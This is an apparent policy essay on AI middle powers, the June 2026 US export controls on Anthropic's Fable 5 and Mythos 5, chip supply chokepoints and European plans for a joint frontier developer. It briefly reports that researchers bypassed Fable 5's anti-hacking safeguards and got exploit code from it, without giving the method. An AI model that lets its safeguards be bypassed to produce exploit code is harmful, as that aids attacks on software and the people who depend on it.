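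India has 11 government-backed AI projects, more than any other country in CNAS's data. It added four computing programmes in the first half of 2026 and is one of the few countries with working programmes for computing, models and data. At a summit in Delhi that February, the start-up Sarvam presented a model with 105 billion parameters, and a university-led group presented Param2, with 17 billion. Both models focus on Indian languages.

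The Indian government promised Sarvam 4,096 Nvidia H100s for six months. On paper, that would provide more than ten times the computation that went into A.X K1, yet Sarvam's biggest model has a fifth as many parameters. Chips may not have been Sarvam's only constraint. India trains very large numbers of engineers, but many of the best work for American companies, and private investors in India have put little money into training models.

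Canada's Cohere is commercially the most successful developer in this group. Its Command A model, released in March 2025, has 111 billion parameters and can run on two chips, which suits banks and government offices that want a private system. The Canadian government committed C$240 million to help Cohere pay for computing power. In 2026 Cohere announced a merger with Aleph Alpha, a German AI company. The merger should bring it European customers, but Aleph Alpha had already stopped competing to build leading models. Canada is most short of the capital that frontier training needs.

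Israel's AI21 Labs released Jamba 1.5 Large in 2024, with 398 billion parameters, of which it uses 94 billion for each token. It was an unusually large model for such a small country, and its design reduced the computing resources needed to process long documents. Israel's engineers are its best asset, but American companies have bought many of the firms they founded. Israel contributes a great deal to frontier AI through these firms but doesn't control any of it. Nvidia, for example, acquired much of its networking technology by buying the Israeli company Mellanox in 2020.

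### Russia

Russia's largest known model is GigaChat Ultra, which the state-controlled bank Sber released with open weights in November 2025. It has 702 billion parameters, about as many as A.X K2. Its design borrows features that DeepSeek had published, but Sber said it had trained the model from scratch. Russia has good mathematicians and programmers, and the AI services of two large companies, Sber and Yandex, have many users. But Western sanctions since 2022 have stopped Russia from buying advanced chips openly, and it has no domestic industry able to replace them. Russia can serve Russian speakers and its own government, but it has little prospect of catching up with China.

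### Who is third, and how far behind second?

Officials and executives in several countries claim or want a place among the leading AI powers. In August 2026 Ryu called South Korea "one of the world's three leading AI powers after the U.S. and China". Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, says he wants Saudi Arabia to become the third-largest provider of AI. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that his country belonged in the top group.

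South Korea has the strongest claim to third place. It came third in Stanford's count of notable models for 2025, had the best model outside the two leading countries in the summer of 2026, and has at least four companies able to train a large model from scratch. The UAE's claim rests mainly on data centres, Saudi Arabia's mainly on plans for them, and India's on the number of people and programmes involved in AI. France has the strongest rival company, Mistral, whose newer Large 4 model may have overtaken South Korea's Motif 3, but no other French developer is close to Mistral.

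South Korea's distance from second place depends on the measure. In capability, the gap was about four months, though it could have been seven or more because Motif 3's lag is uncertain. Even seven months is a short time, which suggests that Korean researchers have most of the knowledge they need.

The difference in scale between South Korea and China is much larger. A Korean team had about 1,000 chips from the government in late 2026, while China as a whole had the equivalent of about two million H100s a year earlier. Chinese developers have also kept up with the frontier for several generations of models, whereas South Korea has done well with one model, from Motif, a start-up that the government then dropped from its main programme. Motif can still apply for other public support, but Ryu has ruled out any special help.

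South Korea could plausibly close part of this gap in 2027 if Nvidia delivers the promised chips on time and the government gives enough of them to one or two good teams. A Korean model that matched China's best at its release would be strong evidence of a third competitor, especially if another followed within a year. The UAE could also move up quickly by using its licensed chips for one large training run, since it already has the money. Neither had done this by late 2026, so the country clearly in third place was still not a peer of the United States and China.

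## What did the US cut-off of June 2026 show about dependence?

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to its two newest models, and the company switched them off for everyone, including Americans. The controls lasted 18 days. They showed that Washington could take a frontier model away from its allies overnight. The allies may still have had ways to respond, because American AI companies rely on Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese factories and South Korean memory, and nobody else can supply enough of these.

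### How the cut-off happened

On 2 June Anthropic widened access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. About 50 organisations had been using it since April. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would get access, including providers of power, water and healthcare.

A week later the company released two newer models built on the same underlying system. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it.

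The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said its other models would stay available.

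*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment article (Winter-Levy, 2026), says the order reversed the access that foreign partners had gained on 2 June. But those partners had received Mythos Preview, and the letter named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so some of them may have kept the older model.

The government acted after Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models, including China's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, Bracy quotes a White House official who gave Politico a different account, calling the controls "a last resort" after hours of begging the company to cooperate. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just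 Set an AI Export Precedent* also mentions a single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, and had promised the government earlier access to future models. Foreign organisations waited longer for Mythos 5, because Anthropic was still discussing its international partners with officials when the controls ended.

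OpenAI also held back a model that month, releasing GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to about 20 partners approved by the government, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). The general release followed on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

Winter-Levy's statement that the government "barred" OpenAI from an earlier public release is probably too strong. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described the government's action as a request, and objected to such a process becoming normal. A White House official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that companies need no permission, pointing to an executive order of 2 June that rules out mandatory licensing. Still, OpenAI had a good reason to agree, because Anthropic's models were under export controls when the request came.

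### Was the order legal?

The Commerce Department cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It also cited a rule about products that might reach foreign military intelligence services.

Both uses were new, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown. The department had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or code, as controlled technology. In three opinions published between 2009 and 2014, it had also said that using software over the internet was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the department control remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought it lacked that power.

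The military intelligence rule was also an odd fit, because it concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, while the letter covered every foreign national in the world. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* explains that the department normally uses such letters to restrict an American company's dealings with specific customers.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also objects that users only type questions and read answers. They never see the model's weights or code, so it is hard to argue that Anthropic has released its technology to them. The government could reply that the answers alone are enough for distillation. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

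An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the controls. Even a strong case would have helped users little while it was pending, because Anthropic had complied with the letter the day it arrived. Allies therefore can't count on American courts to keep a model running during a dispute.

### How other governments reacted

British politicians treated the order as a security problem. Al Carns, a former armed forces minister, said that hospitals, companies and researchers had lost a model they were testing. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called Britain's own AI capability the central question for its defence, according to Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*.

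In France, President Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight (Woodward and Rogoyski). At a technology fair in Paris, French and German ministers called for European sovereignty in AI (Davies 2026, *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech*).

The European Commission published the EU's most detailed plan nine days before the cut-off, so the plan was not a response to it. The plan aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years and sets a target of €422 billion in investment over a decade for chips, cloud computing, AI and open-source software. The Commission had not confirmed where the money would come from. Only about a tenth of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control. Canada also published its AI strategy, which promised to strengthen Canadian sovereignty,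 shortly before the cut-off.

Nolan quotes no Japanese official. Japan, South Korea and Britain all belong to Pax Silica, an American-led alliance meant to secure chip supplies and keep allies within an American AI system. The order made membership harder for their governments to defend at home.

Many critics called the order a "kill switch". Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that it was not deliberately aimed at Europe or any other ally. The evidence mostly supports him. The government was reacting to a reported security flaw, American customers lost access too, and there is no sign that the government demanded anything from an ally. But an order meant to fix a problem at a company in San Francisco cut off hospitals in Britain, and a government that wanted to pressure an ally could use the same method.

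Before June, Europe's own rules had caused most of its delays in getting American models. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases by four American companies and found that 11 per cent were delayed or never released in the EU, and 7 per cent in Britain. It attributed most of these cases to regulation, especially data protection law. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, then the world's highest-ranked model, which was almost four times as long as the June controls lasted. That delay probably damaged trust less than the controls did, because Europeans weren't losing something they already had. GovAI thinks American security concerns may now be the greater barrier.

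### What could users switch to?

Most users had good substitutes, since Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were still available. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few organisations can have depended on it. Some had adopted it quickly, though, and Woodward and Rogoyski report that their work stopped partway through. Nearly 80 cyber security specialists asked the government to lift the restrictions. They said Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", and that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind.

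The June cut-off was therefore a mild test of dependence, because the best substitutes were also American. Washington could have sent OpenAI the same letter, which would have left users abroad with Chinese, French and South Korean models. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model from a customer who has already downloaded it. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that the ban led European and Asian customers to look for less erratic suppliers, including Chinese ones. But Woodward and Rogoyski point out that China could restrict its companies' future models too.

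Non-American substitutes were weakest at advanced hacking. Even Kimi K3, released in July, was far behind the best American models at it. A country defending its power grid might be much worse off without Mythos.

Winter-Levy uses the term "frontier premium" for the gap between the best systems and open-weight or other cheap alternatives. The article combines the size of this premium with the speed of progress to describe four possible futures for middle powers:

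- Chokepoint World
- Tiered Access
- Transform or Die
- Adopt for Advantage

In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large. The United States has the means and a strong reason to keep its best models to itself, and a middle power's best protection may be to supply something American developers need. In June the premium was small for most users, so the worldwide shutdown caused more alarm than damage. The same order would do far more harm if the premium grew.

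### The inputs that other countries control

Neither the United States nor China makes everything it needs for frontier AI, which is the best argument against considering only those two countries. Akimitsu scores each stage of the AI supply chain on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, where 10,000 means a single supplier. The table also lists the main firms and the number of equal-sized suppliers that would give the same score.

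| Stage | Index | Equivalent number of equal suppliers | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge lithography | 10,000 | 1.0 | ASML (Netherlands) |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 | TSMC (Taiwan) |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 | Amazon, Microsoft and Google (United States) |
| Use of frontier models | about 1,150 | 8.7 | About a dozen developers, mostly American and Chinese |

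ASML's machines print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet light. TSMC uses them to make most of the world's leading AI processors, then joins the processors to fast memory in the packaging stage. Stages closer to the finished model have more suppliers.

The memory score understates South Korea's position because it counts the two Korean companies as separate suppliers. For example, market shares of 57, 23 and 20 per cent would produce about the same score. If Micron held the 20 per cent, the Korean companies would together hold 80 per cent, and the score calculated by country would be 6,800.

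Akimitsu argues that the danger is losing these inputs, not paying more for them. If a component makes up 5 per cent of a chip's cost, doubling its price raises the chip's cost by only 5 per cent, but without the component the chip can't be made at all. A supplier's leverage therefore depends on a believable threat to stop selling.

China has shown that such a threat can work against the United States. It produces almost all of the world's gallium, which scores about 9,800 on the index, and processes most of its rare earths. In April 2025 it began requiring licences to export several rare earths and the magnets made from them. Carmakers abroad soon ran short of them. As part of the truce that followed, the US government lifted new restrictions on selling chip-design software to China. But China is a rival with a huge economy, and it doesn't rely on American protection.

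### Could an ally use this leverage?

To hurt Anthropic or OpenAI, the Dutch government would have to order ASML to stop supplying chipmakers, which would first hurt TSMC, and with it Taiwan. The machines already in TSMC's factories would keep working, so stopping new deliveries would probably take a year or more to reduce the supply of AI chips. Withdrawing engineers and spare parts might reduce it within months. ASML would also lose most of its income from its most advanced machines, because only a handful of companies buy them.

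Washington could also retaliate against ASML directly. The company's most advanced machines contain light sources developed in San Diego, and American export rules cover many foreign products that contain or are made with American technology. Since 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept ASML from shipping its most advanced machines to China, which would have been a very large market.

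A halt at TSMC would be felt much sooner, probably within weeks, because AI chips are scarce and buyers put them to use quickly. But North American customers provided about 70 per cent of TSMC's revenue in 2024, and Taiwan relies on American weapons to deter a Chinese attack. TSMC also needs American tools and design software. In 2020, when Washington extended its export rules to chips made with such tools, TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, then one of its largest customers.

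South Korea could stop selling memory, and this too would probably take effect within weeks or months. Micron could fill some of the gap, but not most of it. But South Korea hosts American troops, and Samsung and SK Hynix need American permission to bring new equipment into their factories in China. The two companies would also lose some of their most profitable sales.

Stopping the supply of new chips would slow American developers but not shut them down, because they could still run every model they had already trained. The world's AI computing power has been growing 3.3-fold a year, so after a year without new chips developers would have about 30 per cent of what they would otherwise have had. Most other countries would lose the same supply while China could keep making its own chips, so an ally that stopped the supply to regain access to American models would be helping China catch up.

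American counter-pressure has limits too. Washington can use export rules to forbid a sale, but not to force a foreign company to make one. Even if the government punished ASML or TSMC severely, no American company could replace them for years. Both sides would lose heavily in a serious dispute, so each has a reason to avoid it.

An ally's response could also come too late. Since the end of 2023, EU law has allowed the bloc to respond to economic coercion with measures that can include limits on exports. But the Commission may take up to four months to examine a case before member states vote on it, and the June controls ended after 18 days. The controls were also too minor to justify stopping the world's supply of chips, so a threat to do so would hardly have been believable.

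Using a chokepoint also weakens it. In 2019 Japan tightened exports of three chipmaking materials to South Korea, and South Korean companies found other suppliers while their government paid for domestic production. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the mere possibility that Washington might deny access to its satellite navigation signal helped persuade Europe to build its own system, Galileo. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes the same point about American controls on AI chips, which developers have partly overcome with better methods and a growing grey market. ASML's machines would be much harder to copy, but customers that had been cut off once would have a strong reason to try.

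### Is an indispensable supplier a peer?

Negele and colleagues conclude that Europe's main strategic levers give it only limited influence. Winter-Levy is more hopeful and argues that chokepoints are valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in those that most threaten middle powers. Both can be right, because the Dutch government may be unable to force Washington to share a model, but American officials could still hesitate to cut off a country whose machines they need.

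Winter-Levy also advises countries on what to build, but building takes a long time. The article's example is Taiwan, whose investment in chips in the early 1980s took decades to make it indispensable. A government that starts now may eventually gain leverage, but it will need access to other countries' models in the meantime.

An indispensable supplier is not necessarily a peer competitor, because a peer must be able to contest the leaders' position, not just obstruct them. ASML could slow the American companies down, but the Netherlands would still have no frontier model, and its hospitals and security services would still depend on foreign ones. Washington showed in June that it could cut off the models its allies use, whereas no ally could switch off the models that American companies already run.

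The United States and China can't ignore everyone else, and the two-country view is still wrong if it implies that they can. American developers couldn't keep growing at their present rate without Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Taiwan and South Korea could do the most damage soonest, but they also depend heavily on American protection. The Netherlands is somewhat freer to refuse, but its refusal would take the longest to have an effect.

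## Could Europe or a wider coalition build a frontier developer together?

Under RAND's definition, a peer competitor could be a single state or a group of challengers. Between them, the middle powers have most of what a frontier developer needs, including British researchers, South Korean memory, French electricity and Dutch chipmaking machines. But by early December 2026, no coalition had combined these in one developer. The EU was seeking bidders to build large computing centres and had just announced a shared laboratory. The most detailed plan for a joint frontier developer would cost about $500 billion, and the analyst who wrote it doubts any government will adopt it.

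### Europe's computing centres

The EU already has a network of 19 "AI factories", from Finland to Spain (McNeil, 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). These are public supercomputing sites that researchers and companies can apply to use. Jupiter, the German supercomputer in the network, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each roughly as fast as an H100. A training run the size of Grok 4's would occupy the whole machine for about 20 months.

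The planned "gigafactories" would be much bigger. On 30 July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven, each with at least 100,000 advanced chips. If those were Nvidia Blackwells, one gigafactory could repeat Grok 4's training in about two months. All seven would have the computing power of 1.75 million H100s, not far below what China had at the end of 2025. But the first won't open until about mid-2028, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), and many customers will share them.

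The Commission hopes for €30 billion, with up to €10 billion from the EU and national governments and the rest from private investors. Even the full amount equals about two months of Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026.

Governments have firmly committed only a small part of the public money for the EU's AI gigafactories. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), they will promise in advance to buy computing time, which should help the builders borrow, but they won't pay for construction. The EU's promise can cover at most 17 per cent of the cost of each site's computing equipment, and member states must at least match it. The EU has committed €1 billion from its current budget, while another €4 billion depends on a budget that governments have yet to agree. France planned to contribute €100 million, according to Le Monde Informatique's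 *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories*.

Companies were still putting bids together in the autumn. The French computer maker Bull and the Czech network operator ČRA had signed a preliminary agreement to seek a site in the Czech Republic, as Boero (2026) reported in *Après la Finlande, le français Bull veut bâtir la première gigafactory IA*.

The tender also lets American cloud companies become the main early customers, and the services they sell from a gigafactory may be exempt from its sovereignty conditions. This makes commercial sense because lenders want large customers and few European companies need that many chips. But a gigafactory could then open on time and fill up with customers while doing very little for European model developers.

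Nineteen EU countries plan to put more than €10 billion into AI for industry, in a separate programme with more members but a different purpose, according to *Europe's billion-euro offensive* (Krempl, 2026).

### A shared laboratory

The closest thing to a joint European developer is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. The Élysée, the French president's office, announced in *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) that the initiative would combine public computing capacity with private investment.

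EFAI will be a non-profit laboratory, and private partners have promised it €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027. Paperjam's *IA* reports that the member states have not yet settled what each will contribute.

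Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) gives the only published figure for EFAI's computing power, 100 million chip-hours a year. AI agents write that site's articles and nobody reads them before publication, so the figure needs confirmation. If it is right, EFAI could run about 11,400 chips all year. If those chips were as fast as H100s, they would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, a little more than the threshold in California's frontier AI law. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take them three and a half years.

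EFAI may not attempt such a run, because it intends to study new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) calls this kind of bet a long shot. He argues that a leading developer with far more chips will probably find any better method first. A small laboratory might still get lucky, and seven governments can easily afford the bet.

Eight large European companies, among them Airbus, ASML, Mistral and Siemens, also promised joint AI projects in Paris that week. Mistral and ASML plan to develop computing capacity for leading models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. The French presidency said the eight companies' projects could add up to €150 billion a year to European GDP by 2030–35, but the companies have not committed anything like that sum. Another 80 companies presented about 30 projects worth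 a little over €3 billion.

### Alliances that reach beyond the EU

Canada and Germany formed a Sovereign Technology Alliance in early 2026 to cooperate on AI research and computing, and the merger of Cohere with Aleph Alpha gave the two countries a shared AI company. In the autumn, Canadian researchers and start-ups also gained access to Jupiter and the EU's other supercomputers. Even together, Canada and the EU have far less computing power than the giant American data centres, as Loupia (2026) notes in *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs*.

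Britain has concentrated on security. In April 2026 its technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the country would work with France, Germany and Canada on testing advanced models, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). These agreements let countries share machines and knowledge, but none funds a joint frontier developer.

### The $500 billion proposal

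Leicht wrote *The Moonshot* just after the June cut-off to work out what a serious attempt would require. Its founding members would be the EU, Canada and Australia. Britain, Japan and South Korea would have an open invitation, but Leicht doubts they would reliably join, because they depend on American security guarantees. The coalition would therefore start without the potential members that have the best researchers and models.

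He estimates the cost at about $500 billion over four years. His separate estimates add up to roughly that total.

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| 3 million Blackwell-class chips and the data centres to hold them | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to limit political opposition | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Computing power to use before the data centres open | $25 billion |
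| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Access to foreign AI agents | $3 billion |
| **Total** | **$486–511 billion** |

The political payments would include cheaper electricity for industry and money for regions that host data centres. Leicht calls them bribes, but notes that some governments were already considering similar spending.

Three million Blackwells would match the computing power of 7.5 million H100s, nearly four times what all of China had at the end of 2025. They could repeat Grok 4's training in about two days and would need 5 to 6 gigawatts of power. Leicht would spread the sites across countries with spare electricity or fast construction, such as France, Finland and Australia.

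He warns that his numbers could be off by a lot. He budgets almost $100,000 per chip, including the data centres, about twice what the Commission's estimate of €4–5 billion per gigafactory implies. He deliberately allows for inexperience and a tight market, but if the Commission is right, the project could cost over $100 billion less. Some of the staff costs also look too high. He budgets $10 billion for about 150 senior researchers, but paying them the $5–8 million a year each that he assumes would cost at most $4.8 billion over four years.

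The project's whole budget is about two and a quarter times Amazon's capital spending for 2026. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan to spend more than the project's whole budget that year. Leicht considers such comparisons misleading because those companies must serve billions of people, while the project could focus on research for its first few years. A fairer comparison is with a single developer. The project would spend about $70 billion a year on chips and data centres, slightly more than OpenAI's average annual payment under its contract with Oracle.

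Rich countries could afford this. Even if the EU paid for everything, the average annual cost would be about 0.6 per cent of its GDP. Governments have spent more in emergencies, but voters could see those emergencies.

Leicht would run the project like a private company, with about seven founders chosen for their research judgement and their ability to build a large organisation. The company would buy about half of the coalition's AI sector, including teams from Mistral and Cohere, and absorb what it bought without keeping the existing structures. He thinks leading researchers would not join an enlarged version of a company they see as having failed. Each government would appoint a senior "czar" who would deal with the company but stay out of technical work.

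If all goes well, Leicht expects a first model a few months behind the frontier soon after the first data centres open, and a true frontier model within two years of the launch. This timeline is optimistic. xAI and Meta had money, chips and experienced staff from the beginning, yet Leicht himself mentions that xAI now rents computing power to Anthropic and that Meta's AI laboratory is struggling.

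### How far does Leicht endorse it?

Leicht says readers can take the essay as a plan or as proof that the idea is absurd. He thinks the logic is sound if the best models give their owners a decisive advantage and allies can't rely on Washington for access, and he saw growing evidence for both. But he writes that "in the real world, none of this will happen", and that access deals and good use of American models remain the best option for now.

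He argues more firmly against building a developer that stays a few months behind the frontier. If Washington withholds its best models, he says, such a developer will be of little help because it can no longer copy or even observe the frontier. If Washington keeps selling them, countries can buy them and save the money.

This leaves out intermediate cases like the June controls, where a restriction lasts a few weeks or covers only some uses. A fairly good domestic model would have given hospitals and companies something to switch to, and it might have made American suppliers a little more careful. Leicht concedes some of these benefits and supports encouraging such developers if it can be done cheaply.

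### Should middle powers aim for the frontier at all?

The Brookings paper starts from the view that no middle power can match the United States or China across the whole AI industry, and that even a coalition couldn't match their spending. It proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea keep enough capacity of their own to have a real choice of suppliers. They would share what needs scale, such as large training runs and computing centres, and build their own applications on top.

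It recommends focusing on AI for factories, robots and essential services, where American companies are less dominant. China is already very strong there, with 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, so the coalition shouldn't try to compete on price. It should aim for customers such as hospitals, railways and power grids, for which a trustworthy operator matters more than a low price. Governments could create this market. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, so spending even 1 per cent of that with the coalition's suppliers would bring them €20 billion annually.

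The paper's suggested starting point is Noetra, a Japanese developer with 44 investors. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips for models that control robots and machines. If each chip does the work of five H100s, the cluster could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about three and a half months. Noetra would then have more computing power than any South Korean team has had so far. Its main models are due around 2028 and 2030.

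The Brookings goal is more modest than Leicht's but not much cheaper. By the paper's own estimate, reaching it would take several hundred billion dollars over several years, and existing European and national funds could provide only tens of billions.

*Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario that a group of AI researchers published on 11 June 2026, instead depicts Europe sliding into irrelevance as it falls behind in AI. Jahangir (2026) notes in *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?* that the scenario imagined an American cut-off of access in 2029, and that a real one came the day after publication.

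The main remedy in the scenario *Europe 2031* is to build data centres on a wartime scale with American cloud companies, in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. A small group led by the Netherlands, Germany and France would bargain on behalf of Europe and partners such as Britain, Canada and Japan. *Europe 2031* expects companies and governments to hesitate before cutting off a continent that hosts much of the world's computing power. Frederike Kaltheuner, in *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*, adds that the data centres would mostly run models rather than train them.

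That might work if Europe hosted a large share. It now hosts about 5 per cent, and the owners could often move their work to other sites. The guarantee would also depend on Washington's willingness to honour it. The economist Cristina Caffarra, who campaigns for European-owned technology, attacked this approach as vassalage in October 2026.

Caudron makes a similar objection in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*. He argues that more American data centres would make Europe more dependent, because American companies must obey American law wherever their machines are. He wants Europe to stop racing to build the most powerful model and instead compete to put AI to the best use, mostly with open-weight models. He compares a frontier model to a Ferrari in Paris, where bicycles, minibuses and good public transport are more useful.

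He is clearly right about translating documents or answering routine questions. He is less convincing about security, where he thinks no superpower could use AI as a weapon without bringing down the world order and itself with it. Criminals and hostile states can attack a hospital without bringing down the world order, and the hospital's defenders may need the best model available.

RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* also favours developing useful applications over frontier models, and wants Britain and Canada to pool their resources to do so. *Europe 2031 a response and call for open ended inquiry*, another critique of the scenario, objects to the idea of a race because ranking everyone on one scale hides strengths such as Europe's market and ASML. Those strengths are a good reason to doubt that Europe is doomed without a frontier model, but they don't make it a peer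 in building one.

### Making decisions in time

The gigafactories are an example of how slowly the EU moves. The Commission announced them in February 2025, invited bids 17 months later and expects the first to open in mid-2028. If the cost of a leading training run keeps growing by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year, it will be 10 to 65 times higher when the first gigafactory opens than it was at the announcement.

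An EU envoy said in November 2026 that Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up (Euronews, *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China*, 2026). By that estimate, time would run out around when the first gigafactory opens, or some months earlier.

Money is part of the reason for the delay. All member states must agree on the EU's long-term budget, and the EU starts repaying its pandemic borrowing in 2028. Brookings suggests a joint bond for AI but expects legal challenges.

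Governments can move faster when they are frightened. Leicht cites Germany, which built terminals for liquefied gas within ten months after Russia cut supplies in 2022, but that was one country using familiar technology. A coalition of a few willing governments, like EFAI's seven, could avoid some of the EU's delays if its members paid their contributions at the start.

### Buying chips from a rival

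Every proposal depends on American-designed chips. Leicht expects Washington to restrict sales once it takes the project seriously, and to offer individual members data centres or exemptions if they leave. Washington already seems wary of rival groups. Brookings cites a draft State Department letter telling partners not to join "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters, which reported on the draft in August, could not confirm whether officials would send it.

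Leicht's answer is a "coercion shield". If Washington blocked the chips, the coalition would withhold chipmaking machines and materials, and Nvidia would have a strong reason to lobby on the coalition's behalf. The coalition would ask only to keep buying chips, which Washington could grant more easily than access to a secret model. Brookings thinks middle powers should not use these supplies to apply pressure, because that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid.

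The coalition's leverage against the United States would be weakest at the start, when it would probably lack South Korea's memory and would have to rely mainly on ASML, whose refusal to supply would take a long time to hurt. But American officials might not try to stop a project they expected to fail, so the coalition could probably buy its first chips without much trouble. The danger of the United States blocking further sales would be greatest when the project began to succeed.

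### Hiring people who have done it before

Leicht wants most of the project's engineers to come from existing frontier developers, because they know methods that their employers don't publish. He would pay about 3,000 technical staff an average of more than $3 million a year, since the project could not offer them valuable shares. He warns that the chance to learn these methods through hiring may not last, as the leading companies share less information internally and leave more of the work to AI agents.

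A new developer would have to rent AI agents from its competitors, and Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models to build rival ones.

Europe has plenty of people EFAI could try to recruit, including many who now work for American companies in London, Paris and Zurich. But EFAI's private funding averages €160 million a year, which would cover only two or three dozen senior researchers on Leicht's terms and leave nothing for anyone else. Some would accept much less for a project they believed in, but probably too few to staff a frontier developer.

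### Who would control the model?

In Leicht's plan, the founding governments would own the company and share the voting rights. Other countries could pay for access to slightly weaker models. A member that left early would lose its investment. In the Brookings proposal, each participant would have rights in proportion to its contribution, and major decisions would require a large majority, so that no country could dominate or block the rest.

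These rules deal with money and access better than with a crisis. A frontier model can help its owner break into computer networks, so the members would have to agree in advance who could use it that way and who could order a shutdown. If France wanted to use the model in a military operation and Germany objected, someone would need the authority to decide within hours.

Brookings attributes Airbus's success as a joint European aircraft maker to its capital, a company responsible for delivery and firm orders from airlines. It contrasts this with Gaia-X, a planned European data and cloud network that had a standards association, little money and no single organisation responsible for a product. Gaia-X never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies.

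EFAI falls between the two, with a laboratory and some money but no customers. The Airbus comparison is also limited, because an airliner stays competitive for decades while a frontier model can fall behind in months. An AI company would therefore have less time to recover from arguments among its owners.

### What would count as success?

A coalition would have to match what China has done. It would need to train a model from scratch, release it no more than about six months behind the frontier, and release another of the same standard within a year. It could do this with fewer chips than China has, because China's are split among several developers, but one developer would need to control hundreds of thousands of them. The coalition would also need to be able to continue if a member left or the United States stopped selling it chips.

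On Leicht's schedule, a project launched in early 2027 could release its first frontier model in early 2029. The governments would have to choose a developer, commit several years of funding and order most of the chips by the end of 2027. The coalition could still succeed if it started later, but frontier models would cost more to build, and fewer researchers would be willing or able to bring their knowledge to the project.

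EFAI's members could still make their laboratory much larger. The first real sign of whether they intend to will be how much public money and computing time each decides to give it.
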